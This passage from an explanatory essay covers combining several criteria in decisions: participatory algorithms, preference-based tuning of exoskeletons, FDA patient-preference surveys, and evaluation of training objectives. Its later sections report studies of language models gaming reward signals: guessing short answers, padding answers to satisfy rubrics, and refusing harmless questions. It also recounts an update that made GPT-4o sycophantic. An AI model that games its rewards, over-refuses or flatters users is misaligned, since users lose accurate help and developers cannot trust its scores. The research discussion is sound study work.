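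One reply is that people don't vote only for their own interests. Everyone in Lee and colleagues' study favoured charities in poorer areas, and some volunteers gave need as much weight as their own driving time, which surprised the staff. But the participants had chosen to help distribute food, and Lee and colleagues don't know how the method would work in a polarised group.

Another approach is to restrict what a vote can decide. Lee and colleagues suggest limiting participation by "public reason", meaning principles that everyone could accept. Anti-discrimination law already works somewhat like this. For example, the Dutch ruling on Meta's job advertisements did not depend on how many Facebook users objected. Legislatures pass such laws by majority vote, so critics can answer that the majority still decides. But it sets the rules in advance and for everyone, and a single complainant can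 then hold a company to them.

A proportional rule would give minorities control over some of the decisions. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) does this for public spending by giving each participant and each value the group has agreed on a virtual budget to spend on projects. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) proposes a ranking rule for making repeated decisions proportional. On the news site, country readers might get the equal-quality order one day in four. The average quality of their recommendations would rise from 0.54 to 0.565, and local papers' exposure would fall from 50% to 45%.

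Allocating in proportion to group size may be a sensible way to share out something people merely prefer, but it is a poor way to decide what they are owed, because the size of a group doesn't determine the strength of its claim. If 2% of readers are blind, a page that works with their screen readers on 2% of days is proportional but plainly inadequate.

The best role for a majority is therefore to choose among options that already meet a minimum for each group. If the site required a quality of at least 0.6 for both groups of readers, it would have to reject the equal-exposure order, however many city readers voted for it. Both groups would choose the equal-quality order from the two left in the table, but that order gives local papers only 30% of the exposure, so the papers also need either a guaranteed minimum share of exposure or a vote.

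It is easy to overlook people who don't get a vote. Lee and colleagues left the clients who eat the donated food out of the vote, partly because the nonprofit had no contact details for them, and relied on charity staff to represent them. One volunteer who took part cared most about poverty, income and access to food, and saw that the nonprofit's staff gave these little weight. She still called the algorithm fair because everyone had helped to build it, but she trusted the nonprofit less.

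## Effectiveness of assistive medical devices

An assistive device usually has one user, so its settings can follow that person's preferences without a vote. The criteria for choosing those settings can still conflict. An exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the legs or hips, may save its wearer energy but feel unsteady, uncomfortable or out of the wearer's control. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 11 people walk with a hip exoskeleton that cut their energy use by about a sixth. Their average self-reported sense of control over their own movements was 0.80 out of 1 when the motors gave no help and 0.49 when they did, although they had chosen the settings themselves.

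### Tuning for energy and tuning by feel

Zhang, Fiers and colleagues (2017) tuned an exoskeleton to minimise the wearer's metabolic rate, the rate at which the body uses energy. A search algorithm varied the assistance while they measured metabolic rate from the wearer's breathing. This target is objective but slow to measure. In *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had people walk for five minutes per measurement and used only the data from the last three minutes. At that rate, testing 30 settings would take two and a half hours.

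People can judge a setting by feel much faster. In Ingraham, Remy and Rouse (2022), people adjusted the strength and timing of an ankle exoskeleton's push without seeing the values, and reliably identified the assistance they preferred. That study didn't measure energy use, but Schäfer and colleagues did. Their participants used a thumbstick to adjust four timings in the stride, and typically tried about 30 settings in 11 minutes. Their chosen settings reduced energy use by 16.6% compared with wearing the device with no assistance. Allowing for the device's weight, the researchers estimate a 13.1% reduction compared with not wearing it.

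People probably did not choose the setting that saved the most energy. Schäfer and colleagues cite research suggesting that a hip exoskeleton of similar strength could reduce energy use by 20% to 25%. Moving any one timing by up to 8% of a stride made no significant difference to energy use, so many settings saved about the same amount and people could choose among them for other reasons. An older hip-exoskeleton study, *Influence of Power Delivery Timing on the Energetics and Biomechanics of Humans*, found that preferences did not match energy savings. It attributes this to people either being unable to sense how much energy they were using or caring more about stability and comfort.

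For some devices, the wearer's energy use is not a useful measure of effectiveness. The Atalante exoskeleton does the walking for people with impaired mobility, so the wearer need not make an effort. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) found that metabolic rate did not predict what wearers preferred. They also asked three able-bodied people to compare step lengths over 20 trials and fitted a model to the answers. Each person then ranked the step lengths that the model rated best, middling and worst, without knowing which was which. All three people's rankings matched the model's, which would happen by chance once in 216 times.

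### Learning a hidden preference

Tucker and colleagues used preference-based Bayesian optimisation to search for a good setting, with the wearer comparing settings in pairs. The method assumes that every setting has a hidden utility, a number that represents how much the wearer likes it. The program models this utility, chooses the next settings to compare, and updates the model after each answer.

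Suppose a hip exoskeleton can push early, midway or late in the stride, and there are only three types of wearer. The early type has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for these timings, the middle type has 1, 2 and 1, and the late type has 0, 1 and 2. The model starts with equal probabilities for the three types. Wearers' answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, with utilities as the scores.

The wearer first compares early with late and prefers late. Someone of the early type would give this answer 12% of the time, the middle type 50% and the late type 88%. To update the model, the program multiplies each type's probability by these figures and rescales the results to add up to one. It does the same after the next answer:

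| | Early type | Middle type | Late type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any comparison | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After the wearer prefers late to early | 8% | 33% | 59% |
| After the wearer also prefers middle to late | 13% | 53% | 34% |

After the first answer, the late push has the highest expected utility, at 1.51 against 1.33 for the middle one. After the second, the middle push leads 1.53 to 1.22.

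Real programs allow for far more than three types. They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves, in which similar settings tend to have similar utilities. If a wearer likes 12-centimetre steps, the model also raises its estimate for 13-centimetre steps. It estimates the utility of every setting and measures the uncertainty of each estimate.

The program has to balance trying settings that already look good against learning about unfamiliar ones. Liu and colleagues do this by adding a bonus for uncertainty to each setting's estimated utility. Suppose setting P has an estimated utility of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1, and setting Q has 0.8 and 0.4. Q scores higher (1.2 against 1.1) if the bonus equals the full uncertainty, but P scores higher (1.03 against 0.90) if the bonus is a quarter of it. They use a larger bonus to choose one setting in each pair than to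 choose the other, so in this example the wearer would compare Q with P.

Ten values for each of six features make a million possible gaits, too many for a program to update its model of the wearer's preferences across all of them while the wearer stands waiting in an exoskeleton. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) therefore considers only the gaits the wearer has already judged and those along one random line at a time, drawn through the best gait found so far. The program draws a random utility curve from the model and tries the gait that scores highest on it, which the wearer then compares with the previous gait. Wearers can also suggest a change, such as shorter steps, which counts as a preference for the changed gait.

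Six able-bodied people tuned six features this way over 30 trials. Each then compared the gait the model rated best with four random ones. They preferred the model's choice in 20 of the 24 comparisons. Four people preferred it every time, but one preferred it in only one of four comparisons.

Tucker and colleagues ignore answers of "no preference", while Liu and colleagues count each one as a vote for both options, which reduces the uncertainty without changing the estimates. Neither method distinguishes a wearer who feels no difference from one who can't decide between an easier walk and a steadier one.

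### What 20 comparisons achieve

In an August 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, five healthy people tuned six numbers that determine how a hip exoskeleton pushes and pulls during a stride. They made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds, and a session took about 21 minutes, including final checks. In those checks, they preferred the tuned setting to a random one 90.7% of the time.

A random setting is a weak baseline. People chose the tuned setting less often when the random one was similar to it, so the 90.7% is little evidence of how close the method came to each person's best setting. Comparing the tuned setting with a good standard setting would better test whether the 21 minutes were worthwhile.

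The study reports that tuned assistance reduced metabolic rate by 14.5% to 15.4% compared with "unassisted walking", which here means carrying the 3.8-kilogram device with its motors off. The saving is smaller compared with not wearing it:

| | What people tuned | People | Energy saved, compared with no assistance | Energy saved, compared with no device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schäfer and colleagues | Four timings | 11 | 16.6% | 13.1% (estimated) |
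| Liu and colleagues, treadmill | Six features | 5, of whom 2 or 3 took part in the energy tests | 14.5–15.4% | 8.6–13.0% |
| Liu and colleagues, outdoors | Settings from the treadmill | 2 or 3 | 8.6% | 4.5% |

For someone deciding whether to wear an exoskeleton, the last column matters most. The 4.5% saving outdoors is modest, and very uncertain because it was measured in two or three people.

### The wearer's comfort and the technician's aims

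When wearers are asked only which setting they prefer overall, they have to weigh comfort, effort and balance in their heads. That is reasonable when the wearer is the only person concerned, but a technician fitting the device may also want it to use less power so that the battery lasts longer. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such cases by modelling each criterion separately and searching for the whole range of Pareto-optimal settings. People can then see the possible compromises before deciding between them, whereas a designer using Bhatia and colleagues' method has to declare a target set before computing a winner.

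Their algorithm, dueling scalarised Thompson sampling, repeats these steps:

1. Fit a model of the hidden utility for each criterion.
2. Draw random weights for the criteria, adding up to one.
3. Draw a random utility curve for each criterion from its model, and find the setting with the best combined score under those weights. Do this twice to get a pair.
4. Ask which setting is better on each criterion, and add the answers to the data.

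If a criterion such as power use can be measured, the program uses the measurement instead of asking.

The combined score is the lowest weighted score on any criterion, plus a small multiple of the weighted sum. Ignoring the small second part, three invented settings would score as follows:

| Setting | Comfort | Battery life | Score, 0.2 on comfort | Score, 0.5 on comfort | Score, 0.8 on comfort |
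|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 0.9 | 0.2 | **0.16** | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | **0.25** | 0.10 |
| Economical | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | **0.16** |

Each setting wins under some weights, even the balanced one, which no weighted sum can select because it lies in a dent in the trade-off curve. However, the weights don't measure importance. A high weight on comfort raises every setting's comfort score, which leaves battery life as the lowest score and so favours the economical setting. This does no harm when the program draws weights at random to explore, but it would badly mislead a technician who set them by hand.

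Astudillo and colleagues tested the algorithm on six simulated problems, repeating each test 30 times and measuring how much of the range of possible compromises each method found. Their algorithm came first or tied for first on five problems and came second on the sixth, which concerned vehicle crashworthiness. On the exoskeleton problem, two methods adapted from ordinary optimisation were close behind. A version that made the wearer and technician agree on a single answer each time did worse on every problem. This supports asking about the criteria separately, although the researchers also simulated the inconsistent joint answers.

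These tests simulated the exoskeleton's wearer and calculated comfort as a weighted sum of walking speed, peak pelvis acceleration and how closely the body followed its planned path. The driving test also used formulas for lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. The results show that the algorithm can search efficiently if such formulas, with some random error, describe people's answers. They don't show that the comfort formula is right, or that a wearer can judge comfort without being influenced by other qualities.

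People might also have to answer too many questions. The exoskeleton test began with 12 random pairs and continued for another 100. At roughly a minute per comparison, as in Liu and colleagues' sessions, a person would need nearly two hours, though the algorithm may find good settings sooner. Astudillo and colleagues prove that a slightly modified version of the algorithm eventually identifies the Pareto-optimal settings from a finite list, but they don't prove how quickly.

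The wearer and technician must then choose one of the settings. A longer battery life also benefits the wearer, who might give up some comfort to avoid getting stranded. But if the clinic mainly wants less wear on the machine, the wearer has a good case for setting a minimum level of comfort first.

### Deciding which devices to allow

A regulator approves or rejects a device for all patients at once, so it needs to know what risks patients as a group would accept. *Patients at the center of regulatory decisions* describes a survey that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sponsored on this question for weight-loss devices. The 540 respondents, who all had a body mass index of at least 30 (the usual threshold for obesity), chose between hypothetical devices that differed in effectiveness, side effects, surgery and dietary restrictions.

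The researchers first tried out a draft on nine people, as Gonzalez, Johnson and Hauber (2012) report in *Medical Device Decision Analysis*. One practice question offered these devices:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Endoscopic surgery | Open surgery |
| Diet | No sweets or foods that are hard to digest | A quarter of a cup of food at a time |
| Average reduction in diabetes risk | 50% | 75% |
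| How long side effects last | 6 months | 2 years |

People said which device was better for "people like you" and whether they would get it themselves. The main questions also covered the amount of weight lost, how long the weight stayed off and the risk of death.

The draft described devices by 11 features, and most of the first people interviewed could not finish it in time. They also took shortcuts and misremembered details. After the researchers cut the list to eight, everyone finished and paid more attention to each feature. Nine interviews are little evidence, but they support the idea that people simplify a choice that involves too many criteria.

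Some people also answered a different question from the one they were asked, which Gonzalez and colleagues call recoding. Nearly everyone expected to lose more weight than the average patient, and some described the device as "a jump start" for their own efforts. The researchers couldn't prevent recoding, so they added questions about how much weight people expected to lose and for how long, which let them correct for it in the analysis.

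The researchers used the choices from the main survey to estimate how much people valued each feature, and from these values calculated the greatest risk of death they would accept for a given weight loss. For example, suppose everyone values losing 10% of body weight at one point. If each percentage point of risk subtracts two points for a cautious patient and half a point for a bolder one, the cautious patient will accept a risk of at most 0.5% and the bolder one at most 2%. In the actual results, a risk-tolerant patient would accept a 0.01% risk of death only for losing about 10% of body weight for five years.

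Averaging the patients' values would be a mistake here. Suppose three quarters of patients are cautious, one quarter are bold, and a device offers the 10% weight loss at a 1% risk of death. The device is worth −1 point to a cautious patient and +0.5 to a bold one, for an average of about −0.6. But the bold patients would benefit from the option, and approval doesn't force anyone else to have the operation. The FDA's survey used a statistical model in which values could differ between people, so the agency could see whether such a group existed.

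The FDA used the survey when it approved the Maestro system, an implant that controls hunger and works somewhat like a pacemaker. Medtech Insight's *FDA Weighs Patients' Risk Tolerance in Approving Obesity Device* reports that the device had missed its main targets in its clinical trial. According to Drug Discovery and Development, the agency considered the trial, its advisers' recommendations and the survey, which showed that one group of patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. RTI International, which worked on the survey, quotes an FDA official who called the survey the first study to measure the benefits and risks patients find acceptable in a way the agency could apply to such decisions.

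A preference survey can show how much weight loss would justify a risk, but a trial is needed to show whether patients will lose that much. This is a reason for caution about using surveys to make the case for devices with disappointing trial results. The FDA required the manufacturer to follow at least 100 patients for five years.

The FDA's *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information Over the Total Product Life Cycle* (2026) extends this approach to decisions before, during and after a device's approval. It replaced guidance from 2016. Companies do not have to submit preference studies, and the guidance is not binding on them or the agency. The FDA's centres for drugs and biological products have separate draft guidance, *E22 General Considerations for Patient Preference Studies* (2026). Researchers are also using such surveys for mobility devices. For example, Wilson, Garibaldi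 and colleagues (2025) studied how people want a prosthesis attached in *Preferences for Attachment Devices for Individuals with Lower-Limb Loss*, to inform the FDA's decisions.

### When to personalise

Settings that are easy to change and mainly affect the wearer should usually be chosen for each person. In Tucker and colleagues' six-person study, the model's estimates of each person's best step length ranged from 8 to 18 centimetres, almost the whole range available. The average, 13.7 centimetres, would be close to right for three people but about 64% too long for the person who preferred the shortest steps. People also differed in the kind of balance they wanted. A measure that favoured a more dynamic gait predicted all of one person's test choices, while the opposite measure predicted all of another's.

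Pooled data are still useful for choosing where to start. *Influence of Power Delivery Timing* found that the best average timing gave people 60% to 85% of the energy savings available from individual tuning. For running with an ankle exoskeleton, *Characterizing the relationship between peak assistance torque and metabolic cost reduction* found that people preferred similar timings, so one standard timing might be nearly as good as a personal one. Some of a device's settings may also need less tuning than others. Participants in Schäfer and colleagues' study agreed much more closely on one of the four timings than on the rest, and the researchers suggest narrowing its range or fixing it to save time.

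Safety limits should not depend on one wearer's preferences. Liu and colleagues set safe bounds before the search began and let people choose only within them. This matters even more for patients who have lost feeling in their legs and might not notice a strap cutting into their skin. Clinicians and sensors have to detect some of what an able-bodied wearer would feel. All the participants in Tucker and colleagues' two studies, and in Schäfer's and Liu's, were able-bodied. Tucker and colleagues expect people with paraplegia to have different preferences, so manufacturers should check any settings taken from these volunteers before using them for patients, even as starting points.

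### When preferences change

The preferences a wearer first reports may soon be out of date. Schäfer and colleagues studied people who had never used an exoskeleton. They cite a study in which two half-hour training sessions added 8.6% to the energy savings. In another, people needed about 109 minutes of walking, spread over several days, before further training stopped making a significant difference. A tuning session of 11 or 21 minutes therefore records a beginner's preferences.

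The models described above assume that a wearer's utilities stay fixed. In the three-type example, suppose the wearer returns a week later and now prefers the early push to the late one. The program would treat this as contradicting the first answer, and the two answers would cancel out. It would raise the probability that the wearer is of the middle type from 53% to 64%, even if the wearer has come to prefer an early push.

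The simplest remedy is to tune the device again after the wearer has had some practice, starting from the old setting but with fresh data. A clinic could also keep the old answers and give them less weight, since Tucker and colleagues' model can treat some answers as less reliable than others. Repeating a few early comparisons, without telling the wearer which setting they preferred before, would help show whether the device needs retuning.

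Retuning an implanted device can't undo the operation. Someone who accepts a risk of death for a hypothetical weight loss may feel differently after two years of side effects, or after losing less weight than expected. A regulator could ask patients in follow-up studies to make the same choices again. If many of them would no longer choose the device, future patients should know that before they decide.

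## Testing the combined objective against people's overall judgement

After choosing criteria, collecting judgements and computing a policy, a company still doesn't know whether people like the result. It can find out by asking new raters whether they prefer that policy overall to rival policies. It should first fix the criteria, the weights or target set, the rival policies and the number of raters. Otherwise it could try several rules and report whichever one happened to produce a winning policy.

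The raters should be new because the first group's answers contain chance errors, and the company picked the policy that looked best given those errors. The same problem arises when one AI judge both guides training and scores the result, as in Zhang and colleagues' test of PROSPER.

Useful comparisons include the policy that wins the overall vote, the policy that wins under fixed weights and the policy the company uses now. Raters shouldn't know which policy is which. They should also see several runs of a mixture, because one ride shows only a few of its random draws. Bhatia and colleagues recorded five runs of each mixture in each of their simulated settings.

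The company should also ask some of the new raters about the separate criteria. If the policy loses overall but its win share on each criterion matches the prediction, the weights or target set may be wrong, or a criterion may be missing. If the win shares don't match, as happened with the losing mixture R1 in the driving study, the problem may be the survey or the averaging rule, and the result is weak evidence about the target set.

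### How many raters the test needs

Suppose 60% of people really prefer the new policy to its rival. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this, and at most a 5% chance of declaring a winner if people are evenly split. The number of independent comparisons it needs is about

[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 153.

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and 80% requirements. Smaller preferences require far more comparisons:

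| True preference for the new policy | Comparisons needed | Chance of detection with 41 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 11% |
| 60% | 153 | 27% |
| 65% | 67 | 52% |

The driving study's second phase had 41 raters, so a policy needed at least 27 votes, or 66%, to pass the test. If the true preference is 60%, a study of this size will therefore either fail to detect it or overstate it. R2 got exactly 27 votes, so anyone repeating the study should plan for a preference smaller than 66%. A company that tests two candidates, allowing each a 2.5% chance of a false win, needs 194 comparisons per candidate to detect a 60% preference.

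These numbers apply only if the answers are independent. If 30 people each make five comparisons, and answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.3, the 150 answers give as much information as 150/(1 + 4 × 0.3), or about 68, independent ones.

Adding AI judges doesn't solve this problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

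### Sensitivity checks

The company can use its first survey to check how easily it might have chosen a different policy. It should start by varying the weights and floors within the range people consider reasonable. If the winner changes, the survey hasn't settled the trade-off, and someone has to make that choice and defend it. The company could include both winners in the human test. But a policy that keeps winning as the weights and floors vary isn't necessarily the best one, as policy C's loss to R2 in the driving study showed.

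Next, the company can drop one criterion at a time. If this changes the winning policy, the decision depends heavily on that criterion, so the company should check how it worded the question, whether raters could judge the criterion, and whether the criterion double counts something. If the winner stays the same, the criterion may be redundant, or the policies may not differ on it, which is no reason to delete it.

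The company should also test whether adding a near-copy of one policy changes the result. Suppose A′ does exactly as well as A against B, but everyone finds A′ very slightly smoother and slower than A. With floors of 0.4 on comfort and speed, the Blackwell winner uses A′ instead of A for 57% of rides and still uses B for the other 43%, so passengers would hardly notice. But if a near-copy changes the result substantially, as a repainted car did under the Borda count, the outcome depends on how many versions of each policy the company happened to build, and the company should remove near-copies or use a different rule.

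Finally, the company should report the human test by subgroup. Suppose 90 of 150 raters prefer the new policy, but only 8 of the 30 who get carsick do. The 60% average hides this difference, and a separate setting for carsick passengers may be better than a new compromise for everyone. The company should choose the subgroups in advance and recruit enough people in each. If it tests ten evenly split subgroups, with a 5% chance of a false result in each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have a preference.

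### Over-optimisation

An error in the scores, like a missing criterion, is more dangerous when a company trains a system to score as high as possible, because the training also favours behaviour that the scores overrate. Suppose a program generates 100 answers whose true quality and scoring errors are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If it picks the answer with the highest score, on average half of that answer's lead in score over a typical answer is due to error.

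In this example, the chosen answer is still better than average. But training can produce kinds of behaviour that raters never compared, where the score's errors may be much larger. Over-optimisation occurs when the score keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes a method that Gao and colleagues introduced for studying over-optimisation without collecting human answers. A large "gold" reward model labels the data in place of people. Researchers train smaller models on those labels, then optimise against the smaller models. Larger models and more data reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use the same set-up to derive a law that takes the amount of preference data into account. The law explained 97% to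 99% of the variation in their experiments.

A learned score for one criterion can have a flaw that training exploits. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports that models trained with a high weight on harmlessness refused harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another reward model, not used in training, penalised them.

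### Several rewards at once

Combining scores can cause trouble even when each score is accurate. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for an answer shorter than 200 tokens (word fragments). For a 4-billion-parameter model, they measured how many new problems it solved in at least one of four attempts:

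| How training combined the rewards | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 |
| Constraint with a self-adjusting weight | 22.2% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Under the middle four rules, the model stopped working through problems and just guessed, so constraints and worst-criterion rules don't necessarily prevent guessing. A rule that takes the lower of the two rewards gives nothing for either a wrong answer or a long correct one, so a lucky guess scores better than careful working.

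The small weight on brevity failed partly because the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rescales rewards. It generates a group of answers to each problem and measures each reward in standard deviations from the group's average. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and only one is short, a weight of 0.1 on brevity gives the short answer a score of 0.1 and the others zero. The short answer is then about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, exactly as it would be with a weight of 0.9.

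*MO-GRPO* (2025) proposes standardising each reward separately, because GRPO otherwise favours the reward that varies most. The method avoided reward hacking in the paper's own experiments, but solved only 21.7% of problems in a test by Li, Woo and colleagues.

A weight that works for one model can also fail for another. Li, Woo and colleagues replaced the brevity reward with a deliberately flawed one that favoured negative answers, again with a weight of 0.1. The 4-billion-parameter model still solved 61.6% of problems, but a 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0%, compared with 48.1% when they trained it on correctness alone.

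The rule in the last row of the table requires one criterion to come first. This suits correctness, and perhaps collision risk, but not a choice between comfort and speed.

Averaging several reward models helps only if their errors differ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that if J evaluators' errors have the same variance and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is the original variance multiplied by

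1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J.

With a correlation of 0.5, four evaluators reduce the variance to 62.5% of its original level, and adding more cannot reduce it below 50%. Evaluators can also agree and still be wrong, because they may share an error.

Afrin and Shihab had evaluators choose the best of 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Averaging five evaluators' scores, instead of using one evaluator's, substantially reduced how much the scores overstated the quality of the chosen answers. But it raised the share of problems for which a correct answer was chosen by only about 3 percentage points, to 10%, although about 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32.

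### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

Training with rubrics can also lead to over-optimisation. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges compared a model's medical answers before and after training. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of requests when they had the rubric, but judges from the same three models preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't.

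About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including facts, disclaimers or style features, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it was wrong or irrelevant.

The judge can also be a source of error. When Mahmoud and colleagues used a weaker judge in training, they had three stronger judges check the medical rubric items it had newly started to credit. By the end of training, all three rejected 65% of these, up from 39% at the first check. With a better training judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

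In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked an 8-billion-parameter model on difficult medical questions throughout training. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from the training judge kept rising to 72%. Randomly ignoring about half of the rubric's items at each step reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, raising the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%.

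How the rubric combines its items also matters. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised a model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One answer about a baby with a fever ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for that case.

The physician-criteria score rose to 36.8 when the criteria were grouped so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it, and conditions were added that voided a group. This was higher than the score with the weighted sum but still well below the untrained model's. However, judges working without a rubric strongly preferred the trained model's writing.

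AI judges made nearly all of these measurements, so they are good evidence that scores can diverge but weaker evidence about what people would prefer. A company should have people compare several versions from the same training run and stop training when they no longer prefer later versions to earlier ones. It then needs new raters for the final test.

### Why not optimise overall preference directly?

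Separate criteria may seem unnecessary if overall preference is the final test. People's overall answers already reflect the trade-offs they make, while separate criteria require extra questions and leave the designer to choose weights or a target set.

This objection is convincing when there are only a few finished options. A company with five cars and three mixtures can simply ask people to compare all eight. People can't compare thousands of possible policies, so the company then needs a model that predicts their judgements. A model of overall preference can also be over-optimised. The choice between asking people about each criterion and asking for their overall preference therefore depends on which produces better predictions. Overall comparisons by new people remain useful as a test.

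People's overall judgements may be hasty. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), participants who judged comments sentence by sentence agreed about equally with those by an AI system and those by a human. Overall, however, 43.9% preferred the AI's comments and 23.4% preferred the human's. The paper suggests that style and structure explain the difference, though these may be legitimate reasons to prefer one set of comments.

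A more serious case was an OpenAI update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI had no specific deployment test for sycophancy. A separate criterion for sycophancy might have revealed the problem, but some expert testers had also made the overall judgement that the model "felt" slightly off.

Other evidence favours overall questions. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), people were better at identifying which outputs researchers had made to a higher standard when they compared them overall than when they scored them with expert-written rubrics. About two thirds of this accuracy advantage may have come from a link between quality and length. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes against 4.7 for rubrics. The study compared pairwise choices with rubric scores, so it doesn't show how people would do with pairwise questions about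 each criterion. Safe RLHF's workers agreed more often on separate questions, but that doesn't show their answers were more accurate. The case that overall answers are too hasty to use is therefore weak.

A second reply is that judgements about separate criteria may transfer better to new situations. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model score answers on 13 features, such as relevance and factuality, and fitted weights to people's overall preferences. They used the weighted scores to choose the best of 16 answers. On one data set, an AI judge preferred these choices to random ones 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for choices made by a conventional model of overall preference. On another data set the figures were closer, at 58.0% and 56.4%. Selecting answers with the feature-based model also led to less over-optimisation.

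*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a similar advantage on existing preference benchmarks. On one of them, its rubric-based judge scored 90.7, against 84.1 for the best open conventional reward model, although the rubric system used a very large language model. Conversely, *DyCoRM* (2026) found that image reward models trained mainly on overall preference did much worse when comparing images on a particular criterion.

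These results moderately support using separate criteria, but they don't support ignoring overall preference. Go and colleagues needed people's overall answers to set the weights, and the regression method described earlier needs them too.

The third reply, that separate ratings show what went wrong, has the clearest support. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges rated the trained medical model's answers about one point lower overall on a seven-point scale. Their separate ratings showed that completeness had improved by about one point, while conciseness had fallen by almost three and factual correctness by almost one. A developer who saw only the overall rating would know that training had failed but not what to fix.

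*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for this. If an overall verdict weights five criteria equally, a difference in comfort affects it only a fifth as much as it affects the answer to a direct question about comfort. Measuring comfort with the same precision then takes roughly 25 times as many overall verdicts as direct questions. Each verdict also gives information about the other four criteria, so asking about all five separately takes about a fifth as many answers in total.

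Since passengers can hardly judge crash risk, a driving policy that wins the overall comparison should still have to meet a separate safety standard.
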